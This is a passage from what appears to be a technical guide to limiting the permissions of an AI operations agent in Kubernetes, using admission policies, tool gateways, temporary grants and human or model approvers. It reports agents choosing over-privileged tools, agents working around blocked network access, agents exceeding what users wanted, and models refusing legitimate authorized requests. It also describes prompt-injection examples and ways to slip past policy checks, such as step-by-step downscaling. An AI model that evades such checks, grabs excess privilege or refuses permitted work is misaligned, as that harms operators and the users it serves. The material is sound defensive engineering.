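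Agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refusals, though some came from automatic retries by package installers. During an outage, an agent that spends twenty minutes working around a blocked download is worse than one that reports the block to the on-call engineer. It might help to tell the agent about its sandbox in advance, as O'Rahilly and Kaviani did, but Boundary-Bench didn't test whether this saves time or money.

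Davidovich and colleagues measured the policies' downsides but not how much protection they provide. Their list of permitted domains is broad, as it has to be for software development. It includes GitHub and every address under amazonaws.com, where anybody can rent storage, so a hijacked agent could still send data out. A list for ops-agent could be much shorter, because reading logs and changing a memory limit don't require downloading packages.

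That also suggests the checkout repair would be affected less than the averages imply. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team can run the same check before deploying an agent by replaying past repairs inside the planned sandbox and seeing which fail.

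## What can policy engines check that RBAC cannot?

Policy engines can check the contents of a request, which RBAC cannot. A team can use one to let an agent raise the checkout app's memory limit but stop it from replacing the image or setting the replicas to zero. Someone still has to decide which contents are harmful, and simple rules miss obvious cases. In experiments, rules on agents' tool calls stopped most or all of the planted attacks, but they usually blocked some legitimate work too.

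### At the API server or at a gateway

A policy engine allows or denies each request by evaluating rules written as code. A team can review, test and version these rules like any other program, a practice called policy as code. An engine can check ops-agent's requests in two places.

Admission control runs after the RBAC check and lets a rule compare the new version of a Deployment with the old one. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* describes two ways to add custom checks, both using webhooks, which are calls from the API server to a separate service. A mutating webhook can rewrite a request, while a validating webhook can only accept or reject it. If the service stops responding, the API server either refuses changes or accepts them unchecked, depending on the configuration.

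ValidatingAdmissionPolicy runs inside the Kubernetes API server, so it needs no separate service and its rules keep working as long as the API server does. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes it as an in-process alternative to validating webhooks, stable since v1.30, and Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* gives less infrastructure as a reason for building it. Each rule is a single expression in the Common Expression Language (CEL) that produces a single value.

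The second place is a gateway between the agent and its tools. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway sends a policy engine the names of the agent, user and tool, the call's arguments, and details of the session. It then forwards the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. A gateway can check reads, and calls to tools outside the cluster such as the ticket system. The gateway also records a hash of each tool's description at approval and quarantines the tool server if the description changes, so the server's owner can't add new instructions after approval. But a gateway can only check what passes through it. Someone with a stolen token could call the API server directly, so Podala Narasimha repeats the most important rules at admission.

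| Engine | Language | Usual place | Information available to a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | CEL | Inside the API server | The caller, the old and new object, its namespace and a settings object |
| OPA Gatekeeper | Mainly Rego | Webhook | The request, plus copies of other cluster objects the team selects |
| Kyverno | YAML, increasingly with CEL | Webhook | The request, plus data it looks up in the cluster or an image registry |
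| Cedar | Cedar | Gateway or application | Whatever the calling software supplies, such as user, tool and arguments |

Gatekeeper runs Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, as a Kubernetes admission controller. OPA can also run behind a gateway. Kubernetes' built-in admission policies are usually enough for a rule about one Deployment. A rule that depends on other objects, such as "no two Deployments may claim the same hostname", is a reason to install Gatekeeper or Kyverno.

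### From six replicas to zero, and from six to one

Podala Narasimha's example admission policy covers Deployments and StatefulSets (a similar object for programs that store data). It stops agents from changing workloads in certain system namespaces, deleting workloads or scaling them to zero. The last two rules look roughly like this:

```yaml
matchConditions:
- name: caller-is-an-agent
  expression: >-
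    request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')
validations:
- message: no deletions, use a pull request
  expression: request.operation != 'DELETE'
- message: at least one replica must remain
  expression: >-
    request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
    !has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0
```

Suppose ops-agent has permission to patch the production checkout, which runs six replicas, and tries to set the replica count to zero. The caller's name matches, so the rules apply. The request passes the first rule because it is an update. It fails the second because the replica count is present and isn't above zero, so the API server refuses the change.

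If the agent asks for one replica instead, the request passes both rules. If checkout needs four replicas to handle its traffic, the remaining one will probably be overwhelmed and customers won't be able to pay. The rule checks for zero replicas, which is only a proxy for an outage. It can also block a repair, since taking checkout down may be right if a bug is charging every customer twice.

A better rule could compare the two versions of the object:

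```
object.spec.replicas * 2 >= oldObject.spec.replicas
```

This rule refuses any cut of more than half, including six to one. But the agent can go from six to three, then two, then one, because each step passes. A fixed minimum of four would prevent that, if somebody knows that checkout needs four and raises the minimum as traffic grows.

The team should also test other ways of making the same change. For example, `kubectl scale` sends a Scale object instead of the whole Deployment, and the format for that object can leave out the replica count when it is zero. The published rule accepts a missing count, so it may allow a request to scale to zero.

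The condition on the caller is just as easy to get wrong. In Podala Narasimha's full architecture, the tool servers that call the API server run in their own namespace, so a policy that matches only the `agents` namespace would not apply to them. Elsewhere in the paper, Podala Narasimha calls for policies that cover both agent and tool-server accounts. A rule for agents also fails to match when ops-agent impersonates Dana, because admission rules receive Dana's name.

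Podala Narasimha supports the policy with worked examples but reports no measurements. In one example, a planted log line contains an instruction for the agent to scale checkout to zero, and the attack has to get past a separate log-reading agent, the gateway and the admission policy. The last two checks are not fully independent because both test for zero. A request for one replica would pass both tests, although the gateway would still hold it for human approval because it classifies any scaling in production as disruptive.

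### What admission control misses

According to the Kubernetes documentation, requests to get, list or watch objects bypass admission control. RBAC or a gateway therefore has to stop an agent from listing Secrets or searching production logs. Admission rules can block some requests that aren't ordinary changes, such as a connection to a pod.

Policy engines also apply admission rules to one request at a time, so an agent can halve the size of forty Deployments by sending forty requests that are each acceptable. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. These limits are harder to enforce when several agents share one. Zhou and Zhang describe a task that permits one purchase, which an agent delegates to two others. Each may buy one item, so together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance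 and reserve part of it in one atomic step.

Some gateway software tracks earlier calls. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) presents SEAgent, which records the flow of information between agents and tools as a graph and blocks forbidden paths through it. The paper criticizes most rule-based defences for considering each tool call in isolation, and reports that no benchmark attack succeeded against SEAgent. Before SEAgent can be used, someone has to label every agent, tool and database.

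The third gap is that rules for agents don't cover changes made through another account. Podala Narasimha's policy refuses deletions and advises opening a GitOps pull request instead. Once a colleague merges that request, the GitOps controller makes the change under its own account, so the rules don't apply. The same is true of a merged change that sets the replicas to zero. This is deliberate, since a person has reviewed the change, but it leaves no second check if the reviewer merged without reading. The team can apply the rules to every caller, or run them on the pull request before anyone merges it.

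An agent with permission to delete a namespace can reach the same result without a pull request, because Kubernetes' own controller then deletes the workloads inside. The controller again uses a different account, so RBAC has to withhold permission to delete namespaces.

### Rules on tool calls

Three research systems check each tool call before the tool runs. They differ mainly in where the rules come from.

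*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. For the checkout repair, a rule could allow `patch_deployment` only when the namespace is `staging` and the name is `checkout`. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In Progent, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. An automated solver checks whether each proposed policy allows only calls that the current policy already allows. If it does, Progent automatically applies the update; otherwise, it sends the update for approval.

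**PAuth.** In the system that Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose, each service works out for itself which calls the user's task implies. Suppose the user asks to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and each service involved receives a copy.
2. A model at the bank translates the task into a short program in a restricted language.
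3. Ordinary software extracts the one call the bank should expect: a transfer to the card company of the balance divided by four, if the balance exceeds 1,000.
4. The card company reports a balance of $1,200 and signs that figure, so the agent can't alter it.
5. The bank computes $300 and accepts a transfer of exactly that amount. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, the bank asks the user.

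The bank's model reads only the task and the tool descriptions, so an instruction planted in a web page or a log can't reach it. PAuth treats anything that a model has to judge at run time as a value that no argument can match, so it would ask the developer about a request like "fix checkout". PAuth suits the second stage of a staged repair, when the request can be as specific as "raise checkout's memory limit in staging to 512Mi".

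*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) returns to Hardy's idea of an unforgeable ticket. The agent declares a purpose with each call. If the call satisfies a handwritten policy, AgentCap issues a signed token for that action, resource and session. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The policy can also stop an agent from holding two dangerous permissions in the same session.

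AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note. In the checkout repair, this check would stop a log line from redirecting a patch to an object that neither the developer nor any trusted source had mentioned. But if the team treats the cluster's list of Deployments as trusted, every Deployment's name appears in trusted text, so a planted log line could redirect the agent to any of them. If the team doesn't trust the list, AgentCap will reject the patch when the developer writes "fix the old one", because no trusted text contains the Deployment's name.

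The researchers tested the systems on simulated office, banking and shopping work, not on clusters:

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | Little or none |
| Progent, ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or none |
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o, run by AgentCap's developers | 45.6% to about 5% | About 13 points |
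| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% to 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% to 0% | 2.0 points |
| PAuth, original task wording | 0 of 634 calls accepted | User asked in 29 of 100 tasks |
| PAuth, clarified task wording | 0 of 634 calls accepted | None in 100 tasks |

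(AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent are public benchmarks of planted instructions. The losses for AgentCap, and for Progent in its developers' test, are for tasks with no attack under way.)

PAuth's perfect score is the hardest to interpret. Sharma and colleagues made the 634 hostile calls by changing amounts and recipients, calling tools the task didn't need, or skipping conditions. These calls test the comparison, but nobody tried to find weaknesses in the translation. A "blocked" call may also still go through, because PAuth asks the user, who might approve it. The benchmark, which shares the name AuthBench with Yan and colleagues' test, reaches 100 accepted tasks only after the researchers filled in missing details such as times and account numbers. Tickets for operations teams seldom include all such details.

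Two tests of Progent on AgentDojo differ on whether it reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the released software and found that, with no attack under way, agents completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 78.4% with AgentCap and about 81% with no protection. They attribute the drop to policies that limited arguments to values the model had anticipated from the request, so legitimate calls with other values failed. The setups differed somewhat, as Shi and colleagues gave Progent a general rule allowing harmless read-only tools and left out two travel attacks that the later test restored.

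AgentCap had an advantage in that comparison because its developers wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, though before running the tests. Progent's model had to write each policy from a single request. A team that puts ops-agent on call can't read next month's tickets in advance, so its handwritten policies would probably block more legitimate work than AgentCap's did. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once, and they leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

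Some attacks got through because they never called a forbidden tool. AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o include attacks that only changed the agent's written answer and attacks on arguments that the policy didn't protect. In Progent's ASB test, most failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

### When a rule loses its target

A correct policy can still fail if the controls that implement it allow more than it does. Suppose a developer approves the rule "ops-agent may patch checkout in staging". The system that issues credentials has no field for the Deployment's name, so it issues one that lets the agent patch any Deployment in staging. The API server verifies the credential correctly and accepts a patch to a different Deployment, checkout-legacy. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to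 Alice, but the credential lets the agent send any mail.

Their condition for a faithful translation is that every effect the deployed controls allow must be one the approved policy allows:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls let the agent do. These effects are concrete API calls, but the policy uses broader terms, so the mapping α translates each call into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows.

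In the checkout case, ⟦P⟧ contains patches to one Deployment, but the credential allows patches to all forty, so the condition fails for the other thirty-nine. The team can limit the credential to that Deployment by name, as a `resourceNames` list does in RBAC, or have a gateway check the name, as long as the agent can't bypass the gateway. Controls stricter than the policy also satisfy the condition, but they may block useful work.

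Software can check the condition under some demanding assumptions. The policy and the tool descriptions must use a language simple enough to analyse, α must include everything a call could affect, and the agent must have no unmonitored way to act. The descriptions must also stay accurate. For example, if a log-search tool starts sending its queries to an outside company, its description must include this new effect, even though the tool's name and arguments haven't changed.

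An admission rule can faithfully implement an inadequate policy. For example, a rule that forbids only zero replicas satisfies "agents may not scale to zero", but it still lets an agent scale a production workload down to one replica.

### Who should write the rules?

Sharma and colleagues separate the limits administrators set for every task, such as a maximum of $500 per payment, from the narrower limits set by each task. If a user asks the agent to pay $100, it may not pay $499, even though that is below the maximum. The same division works for a cluster, where administrators might require at least four checkout replicas and a particular ticket might justify changing only the memory limit.

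The disagreement is mostly about the second kind. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write policies by hand for every request, so they have a model write them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the policy as security-critical configuration that people write and review for each application. In its review of Progent, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects to both approaches because handwritten policies are error-prone and a hostile tool result may lead the model to loosen the policy. Progent's solver detects that loosening, but only a cautious approver will reject it.

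*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested how well a Claude model could translate 372 written access rules into Rego. With a single prompt, the model translated 15.3% of the rules fully correctly. A pipeline that broke each rule into parts, checked the code and sent errors back to the model raised this to 50.3%. Most of the single-prompt failures were harmless in one sense, because the model produced no code for 295 of the rules. It got 74.0% of the other 77 right, and the pipeline got 90.9% of those same rules right.

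The worrying errors are in code that runs but grants too much access. For example, a rule about "the assigned nurse" may become one that admits every nurse. With a single prompt, the model left out the ownership condition in three of five policies that needed one, and the status condition (such as "pending") in four of nine. The pipeline fixed all of these, but the samples are tiny. In a cluster, the same mistake could turn "may restart checkout while it is crashing" into "may restart checkout". The researchers also generated the tests and the code from the same interpretation of each rule, so the tests could miss a misreading.

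Other results are more encouraging. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a model proposed rules from access logs. In ten synthetic runs, the resulting policies wrongly allowed at most 0.8% of forbidden requests and recovered 56% to 100% of the true rules. One missed rule was impossible to identify because the log fitted a broader rule equally well. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a model as a checker, which found 94.6% of 650 errors the researchers had inserted, including rules that named too broad a resource. A second model from a different family could catch some of the errors the first missed.

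People also make mistakes when they write policies. AgentCap's policy analyser found that its developers' customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. The developers had made a similar mistake in their banking policy. Podala Narasimha's example gateway rules let an agent restart a production service with approval but never a staging one, although the paper's table of permitted autonomy allows restarts in staging. These mistakes block legitimate work, so users will eventually report them, but users are unlikely to report a rule that allows too much.

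No experiment has had people and models write policies for the same unfamiliar tasks. The nearest evidence comes from Progent, where human review of model-written policies cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. The study specified a careful reviewer who refused any unrestricted permission to send money.

It is sensible for administrators to write the outer limits, in a place the agent can't edit, and for a model to propose narrower rules for each task. Shi and colleagues state that Progent's combined policy can never allow more than the administrators' general policy. But in their algorithm, a call that the general policy doesn't mention goes to the model's policy, which may allow it, so only the administrators' explicit prohibitions are binding. An administrator who lists five permitted tools and assumes that Progent will block the rest could be wrong. To make the list a real limit,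 the gateway has to require both policies to allow each call.

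## What happens when an agent asks for more permission during a task?

When an agent asks for more permission, a cluster can grant a narrow permission that expires within minutes, so the agent doesn't hold it all day. These just-in-time grants limit the damage a mistake or a leaked credential can do between requests, but they don't help when somebody approves a bad request. In experiments, agents often sought more power than they needed, and people approved most of what they were shown. AI models acting as approvers caught more planted dangers than people did, but sometimes misread what the user had consented to.

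### From refusal to expiry

Suppose ops-agent may only read pods, logs and Deployments in staging. It finds that checkout keeps exceeding its memory limit and tries to raise the limit. The team could handle the request like this:

1. The API server refuses the patch with a "forbidden" error that names the account, verb, resource and namespace.
2. The harness turns the refusal into a request and sends it to a broker, a small service that issues temporary permissions.
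3. The broker puts the request to a person, a set of rules or another model.
4. If the answer is yes, the broker issues a ten-minute token for a second service account, checkout-patcher, whose role only allows patches to the Deployment checkout in staging.
5. The harness sends the approved patch with that token and keeps the token out of the model's context.
6. The token expires, and the next patch needs a new request.

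The agent needs a second account because a temporary role binding for ops-agent wouldn't expire by itself. With a separate account, the API server enforces the time limit on the token. Kubernetes requires a token lifetime of at least ten minutes, but the broker can end it sooner by tying the token to an object and deleting the object. An attacker who took over the broker could also issue tokens, so the broker's role should list the accounts it may issue them for.

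Granting agents extra permissions only when they need them is already standard advice. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends just-in-time access and credentials that expire automatically. Xu notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed.

### What the request should contain

"I need write access to staging to fix the crash" gives an approver almost nothing to judge. A sound request for the same repair could look like this:

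```yaml
task: "checkout in staging keeps crashing, fix it"
requester: dana@example.com
operation: patch
object: {kind: Deployment, namespace: staging, name: checkout}
change: "memory limit 256Mi -> 512Mi"
duration: 10 minutes, one use
evidence:
- "API server refused this patch: forbidden"
- "last container exit: OOMKilled, 14 restarts"
narrower_alternative: "open a pull request; no cluster write needed"
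reason_not_used: "staging is not under GitOps"
```

The approver can check the operation and object against the task. The exact change matters because permission to patch a Deployment also covers replacing its image. The duration determines how long a mistaken approval can last. The narrower alternative prompts the approver to consider whether the agent needs the permission at all. Zhou and Zhang think an approval screen should show what extra access a request would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists. Sometimes neither option is strictly narrower, and the approver has to decide which risk matters more.

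The model should supply as little of the evidence for a permission request as possible, because if a planted delivery note has misled the agent, the agent's stated reason will be misleading too. The harness can copy the user's words, the refusal and the pod's status directly from their sources. A genuine refusal shows that the agent lacks a permission, but it doesn't show that the task needs it, since a hijacked agent can trigger a refusal by attempting something unnecessary.

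Approval should also cover one operation rather than everything the resulting credential allows. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that ties the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. A custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. In the cluster, the harness acts as the custodian and sends the approved patch itself. If it gave the token to the agent, the agent could change the image instead during the ten minutes.

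### Do agents reach for too much?

The closest evidence comes from ToolPrivBench, which measures which tools agents choose when they are free to use all of them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios across eight fields. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three ordinary and three high-privilege, any one of which is enough to finish the task. The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that have nothing to do with permissions. The agent has five turns, and it fails if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

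The eleven models' failure rates ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Six models exceeded 30%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting work, such as debugging Kubernetes pods, makes powerful operations look like a legitimate response to failure. But the difference between fields is modest. Averaged across models, the published rates are about 34% for infrastructure, 35% for media and 27% for business.

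Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. Such training raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of unnecessary privilege also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models with a label added to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They tested the labels with and without an instruction to follow least privilege. The labels alone reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead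 didn't reduce it on any model.

The largest reduction was on Qwen3.5-397B, but it was mostly a delay:

| Qwen3.5-397B, share of scenarios | Powerful tool used early | Used after trying all three ordinary tools | Completed without one | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
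| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

(The third column comes from subtracting early use from the paper's figure for any use.)

With labels alone, the model usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. Each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt, which the instruction told the model to make. ToolPrivBench's headline measure can therefore make a model look much better than it is. In the rerun without help, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

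The combination wasn't best for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 safely completed 30.0% of scenarios with the instruction alone and 20.0% with both. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This takes some of the user's time, but the model gains no extra authority.

Choosing a tool that is already available is easier than asking for permission, so these percentages don't predict how often ops-agent would make an excessive request. They do suggest that the harness should respond to a timeout or an "unavailable" error with a retry, and open a request for more permission only after a refusal on permission grounds. The harness can enforce this by checking the error code, regardless of how the agent interprets the error.

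### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. It warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%.

These rates alone don't prove careless review. Let h be the share of requests that deserve refusal, c the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

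approval rate = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f.

If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses exactly those and has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random has the same approval rate, however many are bad. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

Anthropic's later account describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

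The testers worked in someone else's test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own service is at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the automated alternative. But an on-call engineer could catch three times the testers' 13.6% and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality, not safety. Even so, a team could sensibly ask its engineer to approve the plan "raise checkout's memory limit and watch the new pods" once instead of approving six commands separately. Zhou and Zhang similarly propose grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold.

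Too many permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A permission granted that way often stays in place after the task ends.

### Choosing what to ask for

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of permission prompts for agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack. These services let a user grant bundles of operations called scopes. The agent submits its planned calls, and ordinary software calculates which scopes they need.

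Let x_v be 1 if the software selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. Let c_v be the number of operations that scope allows, and S_i the set of scopes that allow the plan's call i. The software then solves

minimise Σ c_v x_v, subject to Σ x_v ≥ 1 over the scopes in S_i, for every call i.

At least one selected scope must allow each call, and the sum over the selected scopes should be as low as possible. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope allows the first call and adds 3 to the sum, another allows the second and adds 4, and a third allows both and adds 5. Taking the narrowest scope for each call gives a sum of 7, so the software selects the third scope. If the user has already granted some scopes, the software fixes their x_v at 1 and looks for the addition that increases the sum least. The sum counts an operation twice if two selected scopes both allow it, so the selection with the lowest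 sum isn't always the one that allows the fewest operations.

MiniScope then prompts the user to refuse the new scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. In one example, a user asks the agent to answer an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent's revised plan needs full access to the mailbox, so the user gets a prompt for a permission that has little to do with the request. If the user had already granted full access, no prompt would appear. MiniScope doesn't prevent attacks that stay within the current grant.

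The same calculation can check permissions that a product requests up front. Zhu and colleagues checked ChatGPT and Claude connectors and found six excessive configurations. In one, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time, excluding the time users spend deciding. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. A simulated user who chose "always allow" every time had to answer only the first few prompts, but the agent then kept those permissions permanently. When a language model played a security-conscious user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as a system that asked about each operation. Nobody tested whether real people would read the prompts.

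An operations team could use the same method to choose among prepared roles for ops-agent, though the result would still depend on the agent's plan.

### Rules and models as approvers

Fixed rules give the same result however many requests arrive and whatever text the logs contain. PORTICO's contract, for example, refuses any permission it doesn't list. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a permission ceiling for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text. When an agent later hands part of the task to a sub-agent, it lists the sub-agent's permissions in a structured request, and these must stay within the ceiling. Planted text can't raise the ceiling because the software sets it first. But the software also sets it before anyone has diagnosed the fault, so a ceiling for the checkout repair may leave out a permission the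 repair turns out to need.

A model can judge cases that fixed rules don't cover. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules approve harmless tools such as file search, and a classifier, which is a separate model, approves or blocks each riskier action. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A quick check flags suspicious actions, which then get a slower review with written reasoning. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

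In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, while testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, barely more than the 937 that auto mode stopped alone.

The classifier does worse on less obvious dangers. In the earlier account, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. "Clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the repository's history. Similarly, a request to "fix checkout" doesn't settle whether the agent may delete and recreate the Deployment.

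A command can also match the request exactly and still have effects that the user didn't ask for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed. In one case, a deployment tool that the user had asked the agent to run also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database migration also dropped three tables. The paper's approver tests commands in a sandbox and gives a model a short report of their effects, and it caught both. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. For a Kubernetes patch, the broker could get part of this evidence from a dry run, in which the API server checks a change and returns the resulting object without storing it. A dry run doesn't start any pods, so it can't show whether they would crash.

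Two benchmarks test how well the acting agent, rather than a separate approver, judges authorization. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but a fact about the user or the source makes it authorized in one and forbidden in the other. For example, a memo from either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider asks the agent to email a client's contact list. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both scenarios correctly.

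Ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average when they weren't told who had written a document or what the user was allowed to do, and 49% when the prompt included both facts. Adding a check that blocked every unauthorized call raised the average only to 63%, because the models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. Some refused because the data seemed sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it, and others ran out of turns.

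*DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests newer models and requires them to find the deciding facts in business records. It also scores whether the agent opens protected records without permission. On 100 paired tasks, the best of eleven configurations, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 59.8%. It explicitly refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Gemini 4 Neon scored almost the same, but its main fault was opening protected records too early, which it did in 34.3% of the unauthorized cases.

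Across all models, 78.3% of violations in unauthorized cases were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions after the agent had gathered enough evidence. These shares depend on the choice of tasks, and the researchers selected many of them because models found them hard. In a separate experiment, they gave four models a checklist of conditions to confirm, without saying whether the conditions were true. Without the checklist, the models' success rates on tasks with protected records ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%. With it, all four reached at least 97.2%. A broker could likewise give its approver a list of conditions to confirm for each kind of request.

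Leaving Secrets out of ops-agent's first grant prevents the most serious premature reads. In general, software should decide whatever it can look up, such as whether Dana may patch staging. A model can judge whether the evidence supports the repair, and a person can decide the few requests that remain uncertain or affect production. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Given how its testers performed, that only makes sense if reviews are rare enough for the reviewer to read each request properly. Surapani and colleagues would judge any such system by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users, as well as by the attacks it stops.

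### Approvals that go stale

An approval can be right when somebody gives it and wrong when the agent uses it. Suppose Dana approves the higher memory limit, but a colleague releases a new version of checkout before the harness sends the patch. The new version may have fixed the leak, or may need a different limit. The harness can protect against this by sending the conditions along with the change:

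```json
[
  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
   "value": "registry.example/checkout:4.2"},
  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/limits/memory",
   "value": "256Mi"},
  {"op": "replace",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/limits/memory",
   "value": "512Mi"}
]
```

If the image or the old limit has changed, the API server rejects the whole patch and the agent has to ask again. The harness could instead compare the object's version number, but Kubernetes changes that number whenever the Deployment's status changes, which happens often while its pods are crashing.

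An agent that retries a request can use one approval twice. If a request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the API server carried it out. Repeating the memory patch is harmless, because its test for the old limit will fail if the first attempt worked. Repeating a restart interrupts the service again. The usual remedy is to give every attempt at an operation the same identifier, so that the service can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, splitting the request or switching tools, so the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier. Withdrawing the permission prevents another attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first one succeeded. The broker should treat the approval as possibly used until somebody has checked the cluster.

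Sub-agents can together use an approval more times than it allows. If Dana approves one restart of the production checkout and the agent passes the job to two sub-agents, the broker has to reserve the restart for one of them before either begins. Approvers can also lose track of what the user asked for. Within a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the main agent asks for looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's words.

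### When asking reduces authority

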